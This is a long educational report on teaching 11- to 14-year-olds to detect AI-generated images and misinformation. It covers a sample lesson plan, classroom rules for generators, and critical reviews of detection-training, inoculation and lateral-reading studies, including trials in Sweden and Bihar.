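The following 60-minute lesson for pupils aged 11 to 14 uses the grid game from MIT, the mix of real and fake clips from the News Literacy Project, and the investigation from Edutopia. It gives more time to checking than to looking closely at pictures, because pupils did badly when they relied on looking in both the MIT quiz and the Edutopia classes.

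1. Show three short clips, two real and one AI-made (5 minutes). Pupils write down "real", "AI" or "can't tell" for each, with a reason. Do not give the answers yet.
2. Play the grid game on paper (20 minutes). MIT STEP Lab's *2.2 How do GANs Work?* has a printable version. Use faces for the first game, then swap roles and use letters of the alphabet.
3. Ask the class when, during the game, anybody checked whether the face belonged to a real person (5 minutes). Nobody did, because the discriminators checked only whether it looked like a face. Explain that newer generators start from noise and work differently, but also learn only what pictures look like.
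4. Show a picture that you generated earlier of a fox asleep in the school library (10 minutes). Pupils write an honest caption, a joke for friends who know it is fake, and a caption that would worry parents. Ask which ones are wrong, and whether the joke becomes wrong if a friend forwards it without saying that it is fake. Ask too who would have to answer the phone.
5. Give each pair one claim to check online (15 minutes). Two of the claims could be false, such as that Weldborough in Tasmania has hot springs and that an earthquake in December 2025 brought down part of a railway bridge in Lancaster. Two could be true, such as that the earthquake happened and that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. Each pair reports a verdict, the best source it found and where that source got its information.
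6. Return to the three clips and let pupils change their answers before revealing the truth (5 minutes). Count how many pupils believed each real clip as well as how many caught the fake.

Step 5 uses well-known cases, so pupils can quickly find a reliable answer by searching. A class that finds this easy could try a claim from that morning that no fact-checker has examined yet. The honest answer may be "we can't tell yet", and pupils should get full credit for it, just as a chatbot should for saying it doesn't know.

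Three clips are too few to show whether anyone's discernment has improved. A teacher who wants to know could give a longer quiz a few weeks after the lesson, with as many true items as false ones. If another class takes the quiz before having the lesson, the teacher will also have the comparison that the MIT study lacked.

### Rules for using a generator in class

In the worked lesson, only the teacher uses the generator and makes the picture before class, so pupils don't need accounts and won't see unpleasant surprises on the screen. According to the review *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025), researchers in five middle-school studies also demonstrated AI tools without letting pupils use them directly. Other projects let pupils use generators under supervision, in the hope that starting early would teach responsible habits. That approach has some merit, since many pupils already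 use these tools at home unsupervised.

Before pupils use a generator themselves, the school should check its own policy, the tool's minimum age and what the company does with anything users type or upload. A 50-minute lesson from Poynter has pupils ask some of these questions, including who made the tool and how much control they have over an account. The MIT STEP Lab advises against letting minors use Stable Diffusion without a parent or guardian's consent. Day of AI names Canva AI and KidGeni among the image generators it considers suitable for young people, but terms change, so teachers should read the current ones.

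In class, pupils should never enter a real person's name, photograph or voice into a generator, whether the person is a classmate, a teacher or a celebrity. This applies even if the person agrees, because a class has no reliable way to withdraw a picture that somebody has copied. Pupils should also leave their own names, addresses and school out of their prompts. Any pupil who sees something sexual, violent or frightening should turn the screen off and tell the teacher, who should not ask the pupil to describe it in front of the class.

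Every picture should have the words "Made with AI" written across the image itself, because a caption can be separated from it. The fox is harmless, but with the parents' caption it could still keep the school office busy for a morning. The teacher should therefore collect the misleading captions at the end of the lesson, and nobody should photograph them next to the picture.

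## Training people to spot fake images

Pupils in the MIT workshops barely improved on a deepfake quiz after a lesson on spotting fakes. Larger experiments, mostly with adults, have since compared different kinds of training. Several also measured whether the training made people doubt real photographs.

### How well people do without training

Results depend heavily on the pictures used. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine earlier studies of realistic fake faces and found that untrained people often did little better than guessing. Most of that research used faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN released in 2020.

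People did much better on newer portraits. In Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 adults took an online test between August 2025 and January 2026. Each judged 20 portraits drawn from a pool of real photographs and images by ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3, and they got 85.2% right on average. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, gives 85.7% for the real photographs and 84.7% for the AI images, so people were not simply suspecting everything. Older people did worse, especially on phones, where accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age. At that rate, a 50-year-old would score 18 points below a 20-year-old. The participants had chosen to take a quiz about AI portraits, which may have attracted people who were good at it.

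Pictures of ordinary objects are harder to judge. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people real photographs and images from six recent generators, all of the kind that turns up in refund and insurance disputes, such as a dented car, spoiled food or a receipt. Overall, people were right 64.8% of the time. On images from the two strongest generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Flux 2 Max, they scored 48.5% and 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

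The portraits were probably easier because many people now know what an AI portrait looks like. A painting-like appearance was one of the clues Kim and Kim's participants mentioned most often. Tan and colleagues told the generators to imitate the bad lighting and clutter of real evidence photographs, and an image of a dented bumper doesn't include an overly smooth face that could give it away.

### Five kinds of training

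Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) recruited 1,200 American adults online for *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They randomly assigned each person to one of five short trainings or to a control group with no training. After they removed careless responses, 1,112 people remained, about 185 in each group.

The first group read five written tips. According to the tips, fake images often have:

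- errors in the body, such as extra or merged fingers
- a look that is too perfect, such as glossy skin
- objects that could not work, or unreadable text
- shadows and reflections that break the laws of physics
- scenes that are unlikely or culturally out of place

The second group read the same tips, each with an example picture and a sentence pointing out the mistake. The example for the last tip was the Pope in a puffer jacket, an odd choice for a lesson on visual errors because an unlikely scene is not a flaw in a picture. Anyone who applied that tip strictly would also reject real photographs of surprising events.

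The third group played a game with the same pictures and tips. Players had 30 seconds to click on the mistake in each image and earned 10 points for finding it. The fourth group judged ten images, five of them real, and learned after each one whether they were right, but received no tips. The fifth group read a paragraph explaining that AI learns patterns from millions of example pictures and then makes new pictures from written requests.

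Everyone then judged 15 images, 10 fake and 5 real, as definitely fake, probably fake, probably real or definitely real. Geissler and colleagues counted both "fake" answers as fake. Half of the fakes had gone viral, and the real photographs had similar themes. The team had not registered an analysis plan before the first study, so they ran a preregistered repeat with 600 new people, of whom they kept 561.

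In the table, discernment is the share of real images accepted minus the share of fakes accepted.

| Training | Fakes caught | Real images accepted | Discernment | Fakes caught (repeat) | Real images accepted (repeat) | Discernment (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 45.3 | 68.5% | 83.3% | 51.8 |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 51.8 | 79.8% | 77.7% | 57.5 |
| Tips with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 54.3 | 81.1% | 83.1% | 64.2 |
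| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 47.1 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 52.5 |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 44.3 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 54.2 |
| Explanation of generators | 64.5% | 84.0% | 48.5 | 71.8% | 80.2% | 52.0 |

In the first study, written tips significantly increased the share of fakes people caught, by 7.5 points, and tips with pictures increased it by 13. The game, the feedback and the explanation gave no significant gain. In the repeat, the game group also caught significantly more fakes but accepted far fewer real images, so its discernment was less than a point above the control group's. Players had practised only on fakes, and had clicked only to look for something wrong.

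The explanation of generators probably failed because it did not cover the mistakes they make. Learning that AI studies millions of pictures gives people no new reason to look at a hand or a shadow. A longer explanation might do better. Geissler and colleagues cite a study in which people who watched a real face turn step by step into a synthetic one became better at detecting fakes. The feedback may have been too short, although in earlier research even feedback on 128 faces left people's accuracy close to chance.

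Participants also said whether they would share each image. In the first study, the control group said they would share about 15% of the fakes they had correctly identified. People who had seen the tips with pictures said they would share only 6%, but the repeat study did not reproduce this reduction. People can therefore share an image even when they know it is fake, as Leonardo Alpuche did when he tweeted the Pope picture.

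Two weeks later, 764 people from the first study judged the other set of 15 images. The group that had seen the tips with pictures caught 68.4% of the fakes, compared with 63.5% for the control group, and none of the gains was still significant. In the repeat study, the group that saw tips with pictures was significantly ahead after two weeks, at 77.5% compared with 68.9%. A few minutes of tips may still help after two weeks, but the two studies had different results.

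### Whether the training cost trust in real pictures

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their tips help people detect fake images without making them more sceptical of real ones, but the evidence that scepticism doesn't increase is weak.

A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. To show that training does no harm, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, here 5 points, and claim equivalence only if the whole range of differences that fits the data lies between −5 and +5.

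For the tips with pictures, the range ran from a gain of 1.3 points on real images to a loss of 9.2. The observed loss of 4 points may be chance, but the true loss may also be larger. For the written tips, the range ran from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 5.9. The paper calls all its equivalence tests inconclusive but still counts its hypothesis as supported, which does not follow. Only the group that read about generators had a range within the equivalence limits, and that group had not learned to catch more fakes.

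Part of the problem is that each person judged only five real images, so one mistake changed a person's score by 20 points. Even if the tips had no effect on how people judged real images, the team would have needed roughly 500 people per group, rather than the 185 it had, for a good chance of passing its own test.

Going by the first study, if people scrolled past 100 images, 5 of them fake, those who had seen the tips with pictures would catch 3.7 of the fakes on average, compared with 3.1 for untrained people. The trained group would also wrongly doubt about 19 of the 95 real images, compared with 15 for the untrained group. That is about six more real images doubted for every extra fake caught. In both groups, only about one in six of the doubted images would be fake.

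If missing a fake and doubting a real image count as equally bad, the training reduces total mistakes only when nearly a quarter or more of the images are fake. Two-thirds of the images in the test were fake. The results of the repeat test were much better. By its figures, trained people would catch 4.1 fakes and untrained people 3.4, while both groups would doubt about 16 real images.

Trusting a fake image and doubting a genuine one are rarely equally serious mistakes. Pupils could decide how many genuine images they would accept wrongly doubting to avoid trusting one fake, as they might weigh false accusations of cheating against missed cases, and see whether their answer changes with the picture. Doubting a stranger's genuine holiday photo does almost no harm, but doubting a genuine photo of a pupil being bullied could leave the victim without help. Pupils might also distinguish between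 doubting an image enough to do a quick search and dismissing it as fake without checking.

### Earlier warnings about general distrust

The worry that lessons against misinformation breed distrust predates this experiment. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 test of six messages on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The messages were formatted as Facebook posts and included fact-checks, news coverage of misinformation and media literacy tips. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

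In the United States, five of the six messages reduced belief in the false claims, but four reduced belief in the true ones by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or less than 0.2 SD. Only the fact-checks in the United States improved discernment.

The details are less alarming for teachers than the paper's summary, which says that all the messages harmed belief in facts. Media literacy tips about spotting "fake news" did not significantly raise doubt about true claims in any of the three countries, but tips about spotting biased reporting did in the United States and Poland. None of the messages had significant effects in Hong Kong, and all the effects on the American participants had gone a week later.

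Later research is mixed. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that a message focused on health misinformation made American adults more suspicious of accurate cancer news. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that inoculation games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more likely to call news unreliable in general. Other pooled analyses of similar experiments, however, have found that people became quicker to call things false.

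Test design may also contribute. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, notes that a study with more false items than true ones can itself make people sceptical. Geissler's test had twice as many fakes as real images, although the control group saw the same mixture.

Most people do not need to be more suspicious of headlines. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which combines data from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people are somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 SD. In contrast, Geissler's control groups were too trusting of images, accepting about five in six of the real ones but missing between three and four in ten of the fakes. A lesson that encourages more doubt is therefore easier to defend for images than for headlines.

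The effect of training also depends on which checks people learn. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* describes an experiment with 1,336 people that compared two ways of verifying news. People who learned to look for clues in the item itself, such as unusual formatting, became more sceptical of both true and false news. People who learned to consult outside sources, by lateral reading or reverse image search, believed more of the true news and less of the false. All five of Geissler's tips are about clues inside the picture.

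### Intelligence analysts, Croatian students and Romanian seventh-graders

Three smaller studies tested training on people who had more reason to pay attention than paid survey participants. Each has a flaw that affects how its main result should be interpreted.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute talk by an expert. The talk covered the same five kinds of mistake as Geissler's tips, using 50 AI images and 7 real ones. The real images had flaws such as compression marks, so that the analysts would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI. Each analyst judged 40 images before the talk and 40 afterwards.

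The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 points from a baseline of 72%. It attributes this to a 14.2-point gain on real images and reports no significant gain on fakes. However, its table suggests that the improvement depended on which set the analysts judged first. Half judged set A before the talk and set B, which was harder, afterwards, and the other half did the reverse. Those who moved from B to A improved by about 10 points, and those who moved from A to B by about 1.

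Kamali and colleagues treat the 9-point difference between these two gains as the effect of the talk, but it mainly reflects which set was easier. The average of the two gains, about 5 or 6 points, is a better estimate. By the same calculation, the analysts improved by about 8 points on fakes and 3 on real images, which still suggests that training need not damage trust in real photographs. But no group judged all 80 images without the talk, so some of the gain may come from practice. The fakes also came from generators from 2024 or earlier.

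The result from Croatia is much worse. For *The Role of AI Literacy and Media Education Interventions in Deconstructing Deepfakes*, Kanižaj and Ciboci Perša (2026) gave 118 students in six secondary schools a 35-minute lesson with ten examples of deepfakes. The students took tests just before and just after the lesson.

| Type of item | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Fake photo | 81.4% | 88.7% |
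| Real photo | 74.6% | 35.3% |
| Fake video | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Real video | 72.1% | 58.4% |

By the end of the training, nearly two-thirds of the students mistook a real photograph for a fake. Their discernment score for photos fell from 56 points to 24, while their rating of their own skill at recognising deepfakes rose slightly, from 3.31 to 3.56 out of 5. The paper's summary mentions only improvements, although Kanižaj and Ciboci Perša had predicted the drop in discernment and discuss it later in the paper.

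These percentages seem to rest on one item of each type, so a harder real photo in the second test could explain part of the fall. The study also had no control group. But the lesson itself is a plausible cause, because it taught students signs of manipulation, such as odd blinking and blurred edges, using only deepfakes as examples. The share of students who knew that asymmetrical glasses can be a warning sign rose from 27.6% to 63.8% after the lesson, but the lesson had not shown them how often real people wear crooked glasses.

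*Fostering Critical Thinking Toward AI Generated Content in Middle School Students* (Ignat, 2026) evaluated a longer, five-session course in Arad, Romania, based partly on inoculation. The study compared 138 seventh-graders who took the course with 137 in parallel classes who did not. Pupils classified ten texts and images as AI-made or human-made. Ignat reports that the trained group's accuracy rose from 51.25% to 68.50%, while the control group's did not change significantly.

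That would be a very large gain, but the numbers do not fit the reported sample of 138 pupils. Ignat reports the test as *t*(39), which corresponds to a group of 40. The averages also fit 40 pupils but not 138. With ten items each, 138 pupils would average 51.23% if they gave 707 correct answers and 51.30% if they gave 708, so they could not average the reported 51.25%. Forty pupils could average exactly 51.25%, and also 68.50%. Either most of the pupils are missing from the result or the paper contains an error. Ignat's single accuracy figure also does not show whether pupils became better at recognising human work or only more willing to say "AI".

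### Whether the tips survive better generators

Geissler and colleagues tested fakes from generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and illustrated four of their five tips with DALL-E 3 pictures. Tips that list generators' mistakes are useful only while generators still make those mistakes.

Guo and colleagues looked for visible flaws in 500 AI-made faces, 100 from each of five generators. Teeth of the wrong number or shape appeared in between a fifth and half of the faces from StyleGAN3, a GAN from 2021. They appeared in none of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5, so checking teeth would not have helped a pupil spot those fakes. Most Stable Diffusion faces had overly smooth skin, but no more than a fifth of GPT-5 faces did. StyleGAN3 also left small oval or diamond-shaped patterns on the skin that were clearly visible only under magnification.

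The same team then trained 524 people, some to spot flaws in AI-generated faces in general and others to spot the flaws of a particular generator. People improved in most conditions, and usually improved more when trained on a particular generator. Faces from the newest generators were not always the hardest to identify as fake. Five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly among the 342 people who returned.

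This is the best evidence that the effects of such training can last and that it can work on fairly recent images. However, the non-significant fall may still reflect a true decline, as with Geissler's real images, and the participants who returned may have been the most motivated. Training for one generator also relies on the viewer knowing which generator made the picture, and someone scrolling through a feed usually doesn't. The test covered only faces, and better generators have appeared since GPT-5's release in August 2025.

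Geissler and colleagues argue that their tips will remain useful because many propagandists settle for cheap, mediocre generators. That may be true of some campaigns, but Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers who used AI to fake photographs of rotten or damaged goods and claim refunds. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people could only guess whether images from the strongest generators tested were real. The participants received no training, so the experiment does not show that tips would fail. But the tip to distrust pictures that look too perfect does not help when someone has asked the generator for a badly lit photograph.

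Asking a chatbot doesn't solve the problem either. The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from Gemini 3 Pro Image.

Before using Geissler's tips, a teacher could have the class test them. The teacher generates ten pictures with a current tool and mixes them with ten ordinary photographs. Pupils try each tip on all twenty and count how many generated pictures and how many photographs it flags as fake. They then cross out any tip that flags the photographs as often as the generated pictures.

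## School trials in Sweden and Bihar

Inoculation and lateral reading do not rely on how a fake looks, so they may stay useful longer than tips for spotting AI generators' visible mistakes. In Sweden, a single lesson of either kind had no significant effect three months later. In Bihar, India's poorest state, a longer media literacy course improved teenagers' judgement, and most of the gain remained after four months.

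### How inoculation works

Inoculation against misinformation is modelled on vaccination, which exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight the real one. A teacher first warns pupils that people will try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to pay attention. Pupils then see a manipulation technique in a form weak enough to see through, and learn why it misleads. When they meet the same technique in real misinformation, they should recognise it and already have an answer.

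In Bad News, an online game, the player is the manipulator. The player opens a made-up social media account and tries to win followers by dishonest means. The World Economic Forum's *This computer game makes students better at spotting fake news* lists the six techniques the game covers:

- impersonating a credible news source
- appealing to emotions
- polarising a debate
- spreading conspiracy theories
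- discrediting opponents
- trolling, or provoking people to get a reaction

Some teachers may be uneasy about teaching deception. The game's examples are humorous and its followers are imaginary, so playing it harms nobody, and pupils can already see the techniques in any busy comment section. But a pupil could come away thinking that everyone online is using the same tricks to deceive people. A class could discuss whether practising deception on invented people is more like learning self-defence or learning to pick pockets.

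*Bad News in the civics classroom*, by Axelsson, Nygren and colleagues, reports a trial of the game with 516 Swedish upper-secondary students, who played alone, in pairs or as a whole class. Their scores for recognising manipulation techniques in social media posts rose by about 0.3 SD after they played. Thomas Nygren, an education professor at Uppsala University, said that competition between players made the game seem more fun without necessarily teaching them more (Gross Hulth, 2024, *Computer game made students better at detecting fake news*). The students took the test soon after playing, however, so the trial gives little indication of what they would remember by the end of term.

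In five experiments with 11,759 people, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues measured how quickly such effects fade (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). Immediately after playing Bad News, players rated misleading posts as much less reliable than non-players did, a difference of 0.78 SD. Nine days later the difference was 0.24 SD and no longer significant. The effect of a written message about the scientific consensus on climate change lasted better, falling from 0.74 SD to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. A short video about emotional manipulation had a smaller initial effect, 0.30 SD, which was still 0.23 after 29 days.

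The best predictor of a lasting effect was how much people remembered. Some people who had seen the video watched a second one nine days later. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 SD if the second video explained again how emotional manipulation works, but 0.26 SD, hardly better than with no second video, if it only repeated that misinformation is a threat. A teacher who returns to the subject should therefore review the techniques and spend little time on the danger. Answering test questions straight after the lesson also seems to help people remember.

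The game experiment mainly measured how people rated misleading posts, which is a weakness because players who had become suspicious of everything would also have scored well.

### How lateral reading works

The idea of lateral reading came from watching experts. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew recorded how ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged websites. One site carried articles arguing that raising the minimum wage does harm. It belonged to the Employment Policies Institute, which sounds like a neutral research body, but the person behind it was Rick Berman, a public relations executive who had long worked for the restaurant industry.

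Slides by the Digital Inquiry Group (2025), an American education nonprofit that grew out of this research, show how long each group took:

| Group | Average time to reach the institute | Share who found Berman | Their average time to find him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 51 seconds | 100% | 205 seconds |
| Historians | 220 seconds | 60% | 361 seconds |
| Students | 318 seconds | 40% | 419 seconds |

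The historians and students tended to read the page from top to bottom. The fact-checkers almost immediately opened new tabs and searched for the organisation's name. They looked through the results before choosing one, a habit known as click restraint, and returned to the original page only when they knew who had published it. Berman's involvement gave readers a good reason to look for figures from someone without a stake in the answer, though it did not prove that the articles were wrong.

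Pupils rarely do this on their own. In Education Week, researchers who study lateral reading described a 2021 test in which 3,446 American high school students placed great trust in a website's superficial features. The researchers argue that chatbots' confident tone makes this trust even riskier.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested six one-hour lessons that teachers in an American school district gave over three months in a compulsory government course. Their students improved significantly more at judging online content than students in comparable classes. In Sweden, Nygren and others built the News Evaluator, a 20-minute online exercise in which students judge news items and learn to check them with tools such as reverse image search. In an earlier test its effect was 0.65 SD, and usually more than half of those who take it start using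 such tools straight afterwards.

Searching works less well when pupils know little about a subject, because they can't tell which results deserve attention. In *Spontaneous Sourcing Strategies and Heuristics in Adolescents’ Evaluation of Online Information*, 130 high school students rated scientific and pseudoscientific posts. Over 60% searched outside the post, but the researchers considered only half of the searches effective. Searching can also mislead pupils in a data void, where most of the pages they find may repeat the false story.

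### One lesson in a Swedish school

In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) tested both methods at one public upper-secondary school. Students answered a questionnaire in December 2023 and April 2024. In between, 198 students in 15 classes played Bad News, 182 in 19 classes used the News Evaluator, and 79 in 9 classes did neither. The game or exercise took about half an hour of one lesson, and a teacher-led discussion took up the rest.

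Between January and March, some classes also learned source criticism as part of a school subject. In history, students examined the online argument about whether the botanist Linnaeus was a racist and whether his monuments should come down. In social science, they compared free speech laws in Sweden, Hungary and the United States. Science classes studied peer review and misleading claims about climate change, psychology classes learned what hinders critical thinking, and art classes manipulated images themselves.

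To test the game, Nygren and Efimova asked students to rate four tweets from 1 (very unreliable) to 7 (very reliable). Three were false and used techniques from the game, and one was true. Three months later, the players had not improved significantly more than the control group on any of the four tweets. Compared with the control group, they had become slightly better at judging one false tweet and slightly worse at another, with no difference on the third.

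The News Evaluator group rated two Facebook posts that students could look up online. Their rating of the true post rose from 2.43 to 2.94, while the control group's hardly changed, from 2.54 to 2.58. The gain of 0.31 SD was just short of significance (*p* = 0.056). There was no sign of improvement on the false post. The exercise also did not create a habit of searching online. Only 13% of the group said they had used a search engine or a similar tool to answer the April questions, compared with 12% in December. The control group's share went from 14% to 15%.

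The subject lessons made no significant difference either. Students who took them and students who did not all rated both true and false news as slightly more reliable in April than in December.

Nygren and Efimova conclude that the effects of short lessons probably fade without reinforcement. That fits what Maertens and colleagues found, but the trial cannot confirm it because the students took no test straight after the lessons. The lessons may have had an effect that faded, or no effect at all in this school.

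### What the Swedish trial could have missed

Nygren and Efimova planned for 1,000 students in 50 classes, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33 SD in each comparison. Seven classes dropped out and many students missed one of the questionnaires, leaving 459 students in 43 classes. With the final group sizes, the same formula gives a detectable effect of about 0.42 SD, which is larger than most short lessons achieve even when students are tested the same day.

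The trial also lost some of the benefits of random assignment. The school's administrators assigned the classes on instructions from Nygren and Efimova, who could not fully control the process. The control group ended up older, with 49% in their final year, compared with 28% of the game group and 37% of the News Evaluator group. The control students did not score significantly higher at the start, but they may have learned more from their ordinary lessons in the following months. Control classes could also take the subject lessons, some of which taught lateral reading. Because everyone attended the same school, students who had played the game could tell friends in the control group about it.

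The trial therefore can't rule out a modest lasting benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely, at least for these lessons at this school.

On the questionnaire, students across both rounds gave true news an average rating of 3.64 out of 7 and false news 3.07, so they barely told the two apart. Those who said credible news mattered to them rated true news higher, and those who cared more about living in a democracy rated false news lower. These are only correlations, so teaching pupils to value democracy might not improve their judgement. Students who found it easy to locate information online were no better than others at judging it. Those who scored highest on open-mindedness were more sceptical of both true and false news.

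### Four sessions in Bihar

*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with about 13,500 teenagers aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the villages to a course on misinformation. The course ran from November 2023 to March 2024, with four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks and homework in between. A state government agency offered it as an official course with a certificate, and pupils attended after school in community libraries.

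The sessions took up the subject in this order:

1. what misinformation is and the damage it does
2. how people's own biases and the biases of news organisations distort information
3. how to judge a source, verify a claim and decide whether to share it
4. why vaccines matter and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims

In the last session, one pupil played a parent who repeats a health myth at the dinner table and another played the child. The child's part was hard in a culture that expects children to defer to their elders. Few pupils could have checked the claim online, since only 11.5% had their own phone and 19% used the internet. The course therefore relied on discussion and printed sheets.

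Pupils in the other villages had four sessions of conversational English in the same kind of classroom, with similar group exercises. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the misinformation course rather than of extra teaching in general. Amar and colleagues also included all the pupils in each village in their analysis, whether or not they attended. Just over half attended all four sessions. Including the absentees makes the average effect smaller, but it prevents the course from looking effective merely because the keenest pupils stayed.

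The effects, in standard deviations, were as follows:

| What the surveys measured | After the course | Four months after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health stories from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true political stories from false ones | not tested | 0.31 |
| Judging which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Deciding which stories to share | 0.21 | not reported |
| Preferring scientific medicine | 0.21 | not reported |
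| Parents telling true health stories from false ones | not tested | 0.27 |

In The Wire, Amar expresses the 0.32 SD gain in judging health stories as a 35 percent improvement, which sounds larger. Pupils could discuss which figure a newspaper would put in its headline.

The health test had eight stories, half of them true. The false ones were that cow urine cures COVID-19, papaya leaves cure dengue, mobile phone towers cause cancer and exorcism treats snakebites. In the control group, 55% believed the claim about exorcism. The course had covered only two of the eight stories, and the gain remained when Amar and colleagues left those two out.

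The political result is stronger evidence that the skill transferred. The course had avoided politics because of the partnership with the government, and the stories in the later survey went viral during India's 2024 election, after the course ended. Pupils who had practised only on health claims still did better on these stories than pupils who had studied English.

Almost all of the lasting gain came from rejecting false stories. Belief in true stories dipped slightly just after the course, but after four months it was practically the same in both groups. Amar and colleagues think a little extra scepticism is acceptable in a country where well-known news channels have broadcast fabricated footage. However, the health test could easily have missed a rise in general suspicion, because nearly everyone already believed its true stories, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. A pupil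 who had become wary of unfamiliar news might still accept that claim.

### What did not change in Bihar

By the end of the course, pupils had learned to judge stories, but they scored no better than the control group on awareness of misinformation, which was measured by questions about how it works, such as recognising the definition of confirmation bias. A school that tested only the definitions would have missed what pupils had learned.

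Pupils' willingness to act did not rise overall either. Amar and colleagues offered them a lottery for a subscription to a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who would counter rumours in a crisis, but the course had no significant effect on these choices. Pupils became less willing to pass on a friend's false story, but no more willing to correct that friend.

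Boys and girls who took the course improved equally at judging stories, but only boys became more likely to say that they would take action against misinformation. Badrinathan told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that girls in many parts of the world face worse consequences for speaking up. The evidence for this gap is solid for attitudes but weaker for the lottery and the volunteering, where the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.15). A class could discuss whether someone who spots a falsehood has a duty to correct it, and whether that duty is weaker for a girl whose family would punish her for contradicting an uncle.

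Government backing helped to persuade parents, but it raises another ethical question because officials can spread misinformation too. A member of India's parliament once held a public event to promote cow urine as a COVID-19 cure, and several people ended up in hospital. John Marshall, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that governments whose politicians benefit from misinformation may be reluctant to put such lessons in schools. A government might also accept the lessons only if they avoid its own falsehoods. The political result from Bihar suggests that pupils could still learn to recognise some of those falsehoods.

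Some of the effect may be due to the teachers. An Indian media literacy organisation chose 50 teachers for the misinformation course from 400 applicants, including journalists and fact-checkers, whereas a local consultant recruited the English teachers. The full course cost about $4.84 per pupil. Amar and colleagues estimate that it would cost under $1 with existing schoolteachers, but they have not tested whether those teachers would get the same results.

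### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the two trials is the amount of teaching. Pupils in Bihar had up to six hours over 14 weeks, with each session reviewing earlier ones, while the Swedish students had half an hour and a discussion. The American lessons in lateral reading, which worked in an ordinary school district, also totalled six hours over three months. In Bihar, pupils who came to only one session did not improve, and most outcomes improved only for those who came to three or more. But that comparison is unreliable, since the pupils who kept coming were probably already more motivated.

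More lessons alone may not be enough. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* describes the Swedish teaching as taking three lessons in each subject. The estimated effects were close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.2 SD either way, so they were probably smaller than those in Bihar. However, students spent much of that time on Linnaeus or free speech law, and classes chose whether to take part. Nygren concludes that students need regular practice in different subjects, which is plausible but goes beyond what this trial tested.

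The official status of the Bihar course is a weaker explanation. The English course came from the same agency with the same certificate, so status alone cannot have taught pupils to doubt exorcism. It could still have made the teaching more effective by getting pupils to attend and take it seriously. For many of them, a well-run course with a lively teacher was also a rare opportunity, while a Swedish student may have seen the game as an ordinary lesson.

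Pupils' initial beliefs probably matter a good deal. Pupils in Bihar tended to believe almost everything, true or false, so a course that made them question false claims could help them a lot. The Swedish students already rated the false tweets below 3 out of 7 before any lesson. They also doubted true news, and rated the genuine Facebook post about 2.5. A game about manipulators' tricks does little to help someone whose main mistake is distrusting a genuine post. The only hint of progress in Sweden was on that post, after an exercise that taught students to confirm claims as well as debunk them.

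The tests differed too. In Bihar, pupils judged short claims, many of which they could assess with some knowledge of science. The Swedish Facebook posts were hard to judge without searching, and most students did not search. Nygren and Efimova also analysed each tweet and post separately, because students' answers did not correlate well enough to form a single score. One answer depends heavily on luck or on whether the student knows the story, and this hides small gains. Averaging over eight stories, as in Bihar, reduces the effect of luck.

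The Swedish trial was too small to detect an effect like Bihar's reliably, and would have missed a lasting effect of 0.26 SD more often than not. The 0.31 SD gain on the true Facebook post was as large as the political gain in Bihar, but with so few classes it could have been due to chance. The two trials therefore don't contradict each other. The Bihar trial is good evidence that several hours of teaching over several weeks can have a lasting effect, but it is still unknown whether a single lesson has a small one.

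Comparing the countries cannot show which explanation matters most, because the courses differed in so many ways. A better test would give some classes one session and others four, keeping the schools, teachers and questions the same. Badrinathan's team is now comparing two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools, which should at least show whether the teaching method matters. Until then, a school with six hours to spare would do better to spread them over a term than to use them in one day, and to begin each session with a short quiz on the previous one.

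### Checking a claim when a chatbot is involved

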